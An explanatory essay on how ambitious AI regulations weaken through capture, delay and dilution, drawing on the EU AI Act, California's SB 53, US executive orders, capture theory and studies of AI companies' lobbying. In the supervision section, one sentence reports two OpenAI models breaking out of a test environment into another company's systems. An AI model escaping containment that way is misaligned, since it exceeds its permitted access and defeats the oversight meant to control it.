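# Regulatory capture and dilution: how ambitious AI policies weaken between proposal and practice

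## What it means for a policy to weaken on the way to practice

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. It is the best-known explanation for why governments often propose strong rules that end up narrower, later, softer or unenforced.

Policies can also weaken because technical standards arrive late, agencies cannot hire the people they need, coalitions make concessions to win their last few votes, or technology changes while the text of the law stays the same. "Distortion" is a useful wider term for any departure of a rule in practice from its original aim, whatever the cause. Dilution is distortion that leaves a rule covering less, requiring less, starting later or being enforced less than intended.

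Most of the AI examples come from the European Union, the US federal government and California. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a class of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. US presidents have acted through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. In 2023 Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* entry now marks as defunct, and in June 2026 Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large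 AI models* (2025), expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers.

### One rule, six stages

A legislator might propose a one-line rule: no company may release a frontier model before an outside test. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In an outside test, people independent of the company look for dangerous abilities and can hold up the release if they find them. The rule would go through six stages: proposal, statute, detailed rules and standards, supervision, enforcement and revision.

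A policy can weaken when a later draft covers fewer models. A first draft might require testing for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a later draft might apply only if the developer also earns more than a certain sum each year. A small company could then release a very capable model untested, even though the wording on testing had not changed. California's legislators made this kind of change while SB 53 was still a bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". One raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer, the category with the main duties, from $100 million to $500 million.

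A voluntary clause can undo a rule in the statute, the text that the legislature adopts, by changing "must submit the model" to "may submit the model". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is not a statute, but it shows how such a clause can be written. It directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. One day of access would also fit these terms. A further clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

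An earlier draft had a longer review window of up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump pulled that draft in May, citing concerns that included the length of the review. The only other notable difference BGR found between the two versions was a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce, so the review was probably already voluntary in the draft.

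SB 53 lost a clause even closer to the invented rule. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the clause would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to report on whether they were following their own safety protocols. The final text requires a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but does not require it to involve any.

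Detailed rules and standards come third. If a statute requires an outside test, someone still has to decide who counts as outside, what they test for, how long they get and which results block a release. Suppose the statute leaves these decisions to a technical committee, and the ban on untested releases begins only when the committee has finished. If the committee takes three years instead of one, the rule starts two years late without anyone having voted to delay it.

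In the EU, the delay did require a vote, but the cause was similar. The AI Act relies on harmonised technical standards. Once the EU has recognised these standards, firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The standards for high-risk systems were late, and legislators gave this as one reason for amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. *The AI Omnibus*, by the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

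Supervision means checking that the tests take place and are any good. With no inspectors, the agency in the invented case can only read what companies choose to send it. The EU has inspectors, but the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The Digital Omnibus asks the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises these models, "adequate" staff and money, but the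 passage contains no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure.

A supervisor who finds an untested release needs a way to penalise the company. If the invented statute has no fines, the supervisor can do no more than send a letter. Legislators can also keep fines but reduce them. California's legislators cut the top civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is much higher, at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

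From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose AI models had obligations under EU law that the Commission had no authority to enforce. The AI Office moved fairly quickly once the enforcement powers took effect, sending its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

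The last stage is revision. Two years on, an amendment to the invented rule might provide that a test by the developer's own staff counts as an outside test if a different department runs it. The Digital Omnibus makes similar but less crude changes. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now requires them to take measures to support its development. Companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, in areas where such systems normally would be, must still enter them in a public database, but with less information than before. AlgorithmWatch and its partner organisations object to the precedent as much as to the content. They argue that if legislators can reopen a law before it applies, powerful actors get a second chance to weaken what they failed to stop.

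They write as critics, and the amendment did not only weaken the Act. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, points out that the amendment did not suspend or defer the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models.

### Telling the terms apart

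Implementation is the work of turning an adopted policy into practice through detailed rules, standards, guidance, staffing, supervision and enforcement. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services implements SB 53 when it sets up the channel the law requires for reporting AI safety incidents. Much dilution happens during implementation, but SB 53's penalties were cut earlier, before the bill became law.

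Distortion can make a rule stricter as well as weaker. The AI Act treats some AI "safety components" of products as high-risk, and by 2026 EU legislators had concluded that the original definition was so loose that it covered systems that posed no danger. They narrowed it to exclude, for instance, functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. The change corrected a distortion if the legislators were right about the old wording; otherwise it was dilution. To tell which, a reader has to know something about the excluded systems, because the amendment would read the same either way.

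A rule can weaken without lobbying. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which national office would be the contact point for supervision under the AI Act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The Act's high-risk rules depend heavily on these national authorities. Governments can be slow to name an office without any pressure from companies, so unless there is evidence of such pressure, the delay counts as dilution but not capture.

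Capture also requires that the industry's influence caused the outcome and that the public is worse off for it. Definitions in the literature differ on the second point. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", which would include a company talking a regulator out of a foolish rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a narrower definition, in which industry co-opts a regulatory regime to put private welfare ahead of public welfare, and they call industry participation an important part of making policy. The narrower definition is more useful here, because the broad one makes capture nearly universal and doesn't settle whether it is harmful. But capture in this narrower sense is also harder to prove. The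 review window in the American order shrank from 90 days to 30 after some in the industry had asked for 14, but that alone doesn't show that the request caused the cut or that 30 days is too short.

Some changes that industry wants serve the public. One of SB 53's late amendments, which the committee lists as a concession to opponents, narrows the law by excluding risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is already public in substantially similar form. The exclusion is defensible, because a model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook adds little danger, and a developer who has to assess every such paragraph has less time for the outputs that matter. But a model can also assemble scattered public facts into something nobody had written down, so how much the exclusion weakens the law depends on how strictly courts read "substantially similar".

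A rule can also weaken through policy drift, losing effect because the world changes while its text stays the same. The usual example is a minimum wage in fixed dollars, which buys less each year that prices rise. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside the law. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology, which can recommend new definitions but cannot adopt them.

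### A rough yardstick

It helps to have some way of adding up losses of such different kinds. One simple measure is:

effective strength = share of cases covered × share of the intended requirement kept × chance of enforcement × share of the period in force

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means the rule works exactly as intended. Air-quality officials have long used a similar method. Under guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017), states estimate what share of a polluting activity a control measure covers ("rule penetration"), how much pollution the measure removes where it operates ("control efficiency"), and how much of that removal is achieved in practice, given breakdowns and non-compliance ("rule effectiveness"). They multiply these percentages to get the overall reduction. If a filter removes 90 per cent of a pollutant, covers half of the activity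 and has a rule effectiveness of 80 per cent, it cuts emissions by 36 per cent.

For the invented testing rule, suppose the final definition takes in eight of every ten models that the sponsors had in mind. The test keeps 70 per cent of what they wanted examined. A company that skips it has an even chance of a penalty, and the rule starts one year late in a four-year period. Then:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.21

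A sponsor could defend each of these losses as a reasonable compromise, but together they leave about a fifth of the original rule. Improving the weakest factor, enforcement, is the best use of effort, because certain enforcement would double the score to 0.42, while complete coverage would raise it only to about 0.26.

The numbers are judgements, some of them hard to make. The yearly audit was one duty among many in SB 53, so dropping it might reduce the requirement by a tenth. But it was also the duty that would have required an independent check on whether companies followed their own protocols, and someone who cares mostly about that could put the reduction at half. The choice of period matters too, since a one-year delay takes up a quarter of a four-year period but a tenth of a ten-year one.

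Multiplying also treats the factors as independent, although they affect one another. Thirty-six people can watch five companies more closely than they can watch fifty. Suppose the sponsors of the testing rule accept a narrower definition that covers only half of the intended models, and the agency, with fewer to watch, catches nine violations in ten. The score rises to about 0.24, so the narrower rule is slightly stronger, but only if all models matter equally. If the excluded half includes the most dangerous models, the rule no longer serves most of its purpose, and the score does not reflect this.

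The score also leaves out voluntary compliance. Executive Order 14409 has no penalty for a developer who declines to take part, so its chance of enforcement is zero, and so is its score. Some developers may still hand over their models, to stay on good terms with the government or because they want the help. The score also doesn't count what a law displaces. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if a city or county adopted them in 2025 or later, and whatever those rules might have achieved should count against it.

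The yardstick measures how far practice is from what a rule's drafters intended, so its largest omission is whether the rule was any good to begin with. Drafters can intend something useless or harmful. A rule that forced companies to run a worthless test would score 1 if every company obeyed it.

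## Regulatory capture: the theory and how to test for it

An industry that wants a favour from government is nearly always a small minority of the voters, and the favour usually costs everyone else more than the industry gains. The economist George Stigler explained in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) why the majority often fails to vote such favours down. Most later work on capture starts from that article, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

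Suppose a rule raises prices, so that each of 50 million households loses $3 a year while five firms gain $20 million each. The households lose $150 million in total and the firms gain $100 million. Yet hardly anyone will take the time to learn about a $3 loss, and those who do cannot vote on it separately, because an election combines hundreds of issues into one choice of representative. Each firm could spend $1 million a year on lobbying and keep nearly all of its gain. A politician who refuses the firms gains no support from households that never noticed the issue, and the firms will back a more cooperative successor. Stigler concluded that political parties supply regulation in return for votes and resources, and that it mostly serves the industry that obtained it.

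Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, for example, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler explained US oil import quotas in the same way. The quotas cost the country at least $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refineries, and existing refiners would have had to share the money with them.

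Stigler's statistical evidence was too weak for his conclusion. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways lost most business to trucks on short hauls, so he predicted tighter limits where the average rail journey was short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. All three patterns held for four-wheeled trucks, but only the railway pattern is evidence of an industry holding back its rivals. Farmers were a competing interest, and a legislator with no ties to either group would also want to keep heavy trucks off weak roads. His other test looked at when states began to license eleven occupations. Only nine of its 22 coefficients were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. An anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In 1976,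 Sam Peltzman extended the theory so that officials weigh competing interests and sometimes decide against business.

### An agency that can stay silent

Legislatures hand most regulation to agencies, which know more than the legislators do. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper; final version 1991) models what can go wrong between a firm, an agency and a legislature. The firm might be an electricity company with no competitors. It knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but the legislature doesn't. Because people need electricity, the legislature has to offer terms on which even a firm with expensive technology could survive. A firm with cheap technology can accept the same terms and keep the difference.

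The agency's job is to find out which kind of firm it is regulating. Sometimes it finds proof, and sometimes it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none.

Let D be what the firm loses if the agency reports proof that its technology is cheap. Passing a benefit to an official is wasteful, so each $1 of benefit costs the firm 1 + k dollars. An illegal payment risks prosecution, a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host, and an official with a sense of public duty takes more persuading. The firm will spend up to D on silence, so the largest benefit it can deliver is D/(1 + k). The official therefore reports honestly only if:

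value of honest reporting to the official ≥ D / (1 + k)

If D is $200 million and k is 1, honesty has to be worth at least $100 million to the official, counting pay, promotion and anything else the official would lose by staying silent. Either halving D or raising k to 3 through stricter bribery laws would lower this to $50 million.

No government pays its inspectors sums like these. The legislature in Laffont and Tirole's model rewards honesty, but it also reduces D by offering terms that leave a low-cost firm less to gain from secrecy. Those terms weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs, so the threat of capture leaves the public worse off even though, in the main version of the model, nobody takes a bribe. An investigator who looks only for corrupt officials would miss this loss.

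The model also implies, oddly, that only groups that gain from the legislature's ignorance have influence. The agency's only power is to withhold information, so other groups have no reason to pay for its silence. Environmentalists have influence if pollution rises with the firm's output, because an uninformed legislature settles for less output. But if they want the firm to install cleaner equipment, they have no influence, because an uninformed legislature gets less of that too.

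These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that only the agency can produce the evidence; if a journalist or a second agency might also find it, the agency's silence is worth less to the firm. It assumes that the legislature wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification, since legislators depend on interest groups too. If legislators depend on this firm, no one is left who wants to pay the agency to report honestly. The model also assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk, though most of the results hold in a variant where the firm and the agency dislike it. The assumption that the firm knows what the agency has found matters less, because an official looking for a deal could tell the firm.

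The assumption that side deals hold is harder to accept. No court will enforce a bargain to hide evidence, so an official who stays silent has to trust the firm to reward him later. This is one reason the benefit is more often a future job than a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a former official's well-paid post at a firm is visible to everyone, unlike a bribe. Officials still in government can see how the firm treated their lenient predecessors and judge whether it would do the same for them. Laffont and Tirole also judged bribes uncommon and hopes of later employment more pervasive. They quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too strictly might damage his chances of a second career.

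Such influence requires no explicit agreement, which makes it hard to identify and prosecute. A firm that hires a former regulator may be rewarding past leniency, or it may want someone who understands the rules.

### Cultural capture

Officials can also favour an industry without expecting a reward. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992, claiming that its credit card late fees broke state law. During the case, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that the fees were subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business because the state's regulation was favourable. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won.

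In 2003 the same agency proposed to widen federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state and local law. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal. The agency kept the core of the proposal anyway.

Kwak thinks many financial regulators had come to believe that deregulation was good for the public, though jobs and money might also explain such decisions. An article on ProMarket sets out his three reasons why these regulators found the banks' arguments so convincing. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people in their social circle. Even an honest supervisor who trained alongside bankers, admires them and sees them at weekends may accept an argument from a bank that would have seemed weak coming from a consumer group,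 and may not notice the double standard.

Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to prove. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes, and that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Researchers can't tell from a decision alone whether a regulator agreed with the banks out of friendship or because the banks were right.

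### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators are far too quick to see capture. They blame some of this on Stigler, who wrote in a later note that the true purpose of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". Anyone using that method looks for whoever gained from a regulation and infers that they were behind it. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, so there is always a winner to find, as the economist Roger Noll observed.

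Their own definition of capture requires that the industry acted deliberately and that the shift in its favour was consistent or repeated. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is in the case at hand, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

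Some famous evidence falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter as a sign that the railroads captured the commission, but it is only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome and contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

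An industry's silence about a rule is just as ambiguous. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust after they complied with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers, who would have to buy the same equipment. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also last because of inertia, public support, or American institutions that make any law difficult to change. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard. A Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that regulators had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they supervised. But Carpenter and Moss think that even in this case it is hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the board's policy.

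The first difficulty in testing whether capture explains financial deregulation before the crisis of 2007–2009 is deciding what the public interest required. Kwak points out that regulators should be judged by what they could have known at the time. Freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules might have made credit cheaper, and a bad result doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable when it was made. The Office of Thrift Supervision's treatment of IndyMac is hard to defend under any definition of the public interest. The agency, which oversaw savings banks, let IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was.

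The higher revenue threshold in California's SB 53 presents the opposite problem, because evidence of harm is missing. Legislators raised the threshold to meet opponents' concerns, and if those opponents were developers, the cause is unusually well documented. To establish harm, a critic would have to show that companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million are likely to train models dangerous enough to need the law's main duties.

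Firms also lobby for rules that help the public. Suppose a large AI developer campaigns for a law that requires an outside test before release, partly because a smaller rival can't afford one. The motive is selfish, and the campaign may well have produced the law. But if the harm the test prevents outweighs its drawbacks, including weaker competition, policy has moved towards the public interest and there is no capture. Now suppose the developer also obtains a clause that lets only one laboratory run the tests, and the developer owns a share of that laboratory. If the clause adds nothing to safety, it can be capture even though the law as a whole is good, so it makes sense to apply the standard to each clause separately.

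*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two real cases in which regulation burdened small firms more than large ones. US drug makers must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. An honest assessment should count both costs. But a heavier burden on small firms doesn't show that large firms arranged it, or that the public would be better off with untested drugs.

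Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture. A climate of opinion that suits an industry counts as capture only if firms deliberately set out to create it and the public suffered as a result. That excludes much of what Kwak describes. If a supervisor drifts towards the banks' outlook through friendship, without anyone planning it, the resulting distortion of the rules isn't capture by this standard, though the damage may be just as great. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, but argue that false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Their standard is reasonable for a historian deciding what happened, but someone designing a new agency has no reason to wait for proof, since a credible risk of capture is enough to justify a safeguard.

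### Degrees and directions

Capture also varies in how much harm it does. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public net benefits of $10 billion if no industry had influenced it. If lobbying reduces the benefits to $4 billion, Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $1 billion, it is strong capture, and the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it completely. The distinction depends on the result for the public, so even an official who serves an industry wholeheartedly might leave a rule that does some good. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the studies in their book, mostly of American agencies, found industry influence that fell well short of control.

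Firms may seek stricter rules or weaker ones. Stigler's examples were of established companies that wanted strict rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are of this kind. Examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that a campaign for weaker rules is easier to organise, since all the firms in an industry can save money from it, while a barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others.

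In AI policy, the barrier version gets more attention. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour its largest companies, which are the best organised to shape them. Dickinson would leave most problems to courts applying the general law of contract, fraud and injury. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a threshold that covers only frontier models today will cover many more as the technology advances, including models from small firms that may be unable to comply.

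Wei and colleagues found that most of the experts they interviewed were more worried about rules that are too weak. They also question the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture, since the warning can serve those companies' interests. A firm that tries to avoid a rule by saying it would benefit competitors deserves as much scrutiny as a market leader that welcomes the rule.

The details of a firm's requests reveal more about which kind of capture it is seeking than its general statements for or against regulation. A company that wants a barrier to competitors would probably favour licences, high fixed costs and duties that apply to even the smallest developers. One that wants weaker rules would probably ask for narrower definitions, later deadlines and lower fines. A company may also want some of each, such as a compulsory licence with an easy examination. The largest firms do not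 always win. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent, which Stigler attributed to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

### The case against a central AI regulator

Some people see the risk of capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. An agency that licensed frontier models would control entry to the market, a power that Stigler thought every influential industry would seek. It would supervise a handful of companies that have a lot at stake and can organise easily, and those companies would be the natural next employers for its specialists. If it refused a newcomer a licence, the public would never see the model it had missed. The airline board, which went 33 years without admitting a new major carrier, is a discouraging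 precedent.

Ball rejects a centralised regulator for reasons of practicality and political economy, and proposes that government instead authorise several private bodies that developers could choose to join. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, so no single one would control entry to the market.

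Carpenter and Moss provide most of the reply. If capture is usually weak, a regulator can be partly captured and still worth having, and it should be compared with whatever would replace it. The alternative might be no oversight, which is also what a firm engaged in corrosive capture would lobby for. Another essay on ProMarket concludes that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation. The electricity example supports the same conclusion. The legislature pays $100 million for an honest report and avoids giving the firm $200 million. As long as side payments involve some waste, so that k is above zero, the legislature saves more than it pays for honesty. The agency is then worth consulting even while the firm is trying to buy its silence, provided the saving also covers the agency's running costs.

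Private bodies would face similar pressures, because they would need developers to choose them. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and according to Kwak, it apparently tried to attract them by promising lax regulation. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom and has government oversee the private bodies. But the overseer would be a public agency that developers would have strong reason to influence. Courts are probably harder to lobby, but a claim for damages usually comes after the injury, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

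The capture argument is therefore strongest against the discretion to decide which companies may enter the market. It is much weaker against an agency that tests models and publishes the results, because such an agency can't shut a rival out. Its staff could still withhold a finding, however. If a bad result would delay a release and cost the developer $200 million, silence is worth as much to that developer as it was to the electricity company, unless someone else could run the same test.

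## How AI companies influence policy, and what studies have found

Companies seldom publish what they ask of officials in private, so researchers have studied AI companies' influence mostly by interviewing people who have seen it at close range or by collecting news reports. Both methods are better for describing how companies try to shape policy than for measuring whether they succeed. In October 2026, a leak provided a rarer kind of evidence, the text of a federal bill that an AI company had written and given to Congress.

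### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They named these six most often:

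| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the favourable part | 9 |
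| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Reaching officials through the press | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be easier than fighting a bill, because a company does not have to defeat a rule that nobody proposes. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would cause the United States to lose its race with China, and hosting workshops on which risks deserve attention. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies on how they will test for and handle severe risks from their models. Legislators may take these frameworks, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as their starting point. The former staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and produces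 most of them. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can do good.

A company can achieve academic capture by giving researchers who already agree with it a professorship, a seat on an advisory board or access to computers that their university could not afford. Their work may be honest, but officials will hear more of it than of their critics' work.

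Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI developers did not yet have this aim because they had not managed to make a business of their products. That reason is less convincing now. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Another interviewee gave a reason that remains more plausible, which is that regulation adds little to the barrier newcomers already face when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

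The counts in the table show how many interviews raised a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small, at 17 interviews, the researchers chose people partly by convenience, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. Developers' own staff could have described the same meetings from the other side, though they would have had reasons to play them down. Nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviewees had little to say about weak enforcement. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, and people who disagree about its purpose will have trouble agreeing on whether an industry has distorted it.

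### Counting cases in the news

A larger and more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), used newspapers instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues compiled 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from the literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

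The two most common groups of patterns were "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". Narrative capture consisted mostly of claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Elusion of law covered violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The study also found cases of lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, and public officials owning shares in regulated companies.

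The catalogue is useful, but its total of 249 can't show that influence changed an outcome. If ten articles quoted executives saying that a clause would stifle innovation, researchers would record ten cases of narrative capture even if the legislature adopted the clause unchanged. They would miss a phone call that persuaded legislators to drop the clause if no journalist heard of it. The total also depends on how many articles the researchers read and how much the press covered each event.

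Companies fought hard to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act, but the final text regulates them. The companies may still have weakened the duties it imposes. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what they asked for with successive drafts, and ideally with clauses that no company had lobbied on.

The criteria for counting cases also have problems. A company can break copyright law without influencing any rule, and an executive who says a rule would stifle innovation may be right. In a comment on the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* page, the speaker concedes that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, but thinks the attempts hint at one.

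### Lobbyists, meetings and jobs

Public registers give some idea of who has access to officials. Wei and colleagues collected figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. AI companies and their associations accounted for 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023.

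Some imbalance is expected, since companies know the technology and would have to follow the rules. The registers also miss a lot. Interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, which lets their members sound more welcoming in public. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation publicly are much less supportive in private.

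Political money can influence policy before anyone spends it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may drop a clause without hearing from a donor, and donation records would not show this.

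People also move between government and the companies, a pattern known as the revolving door. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. In Washington, Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have secured the second seat, but as one of the largest companies in the field, Microsoft might have had two anyway.

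Some interviewees did not see this as a major problem in early 2024, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. A company's survival could then depend on how an agency reads one line of a law, and the people who wrote that line would be very valuable to the company. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

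Companies also help pay for some technical posts in government. The former staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because industry funding makes staff more reluctant to regulate, or because people who understand the technology can recognise an unworkable rule.

### A bill written by an AI company

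Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has for years presented itself as the AI company most in favour of regulation. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal law, which proposed that any preemption of state law should be narrow, that courts should resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour, and that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would also require developers to hire independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

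On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It differed from the June framework on some of these points. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that evaluators would certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

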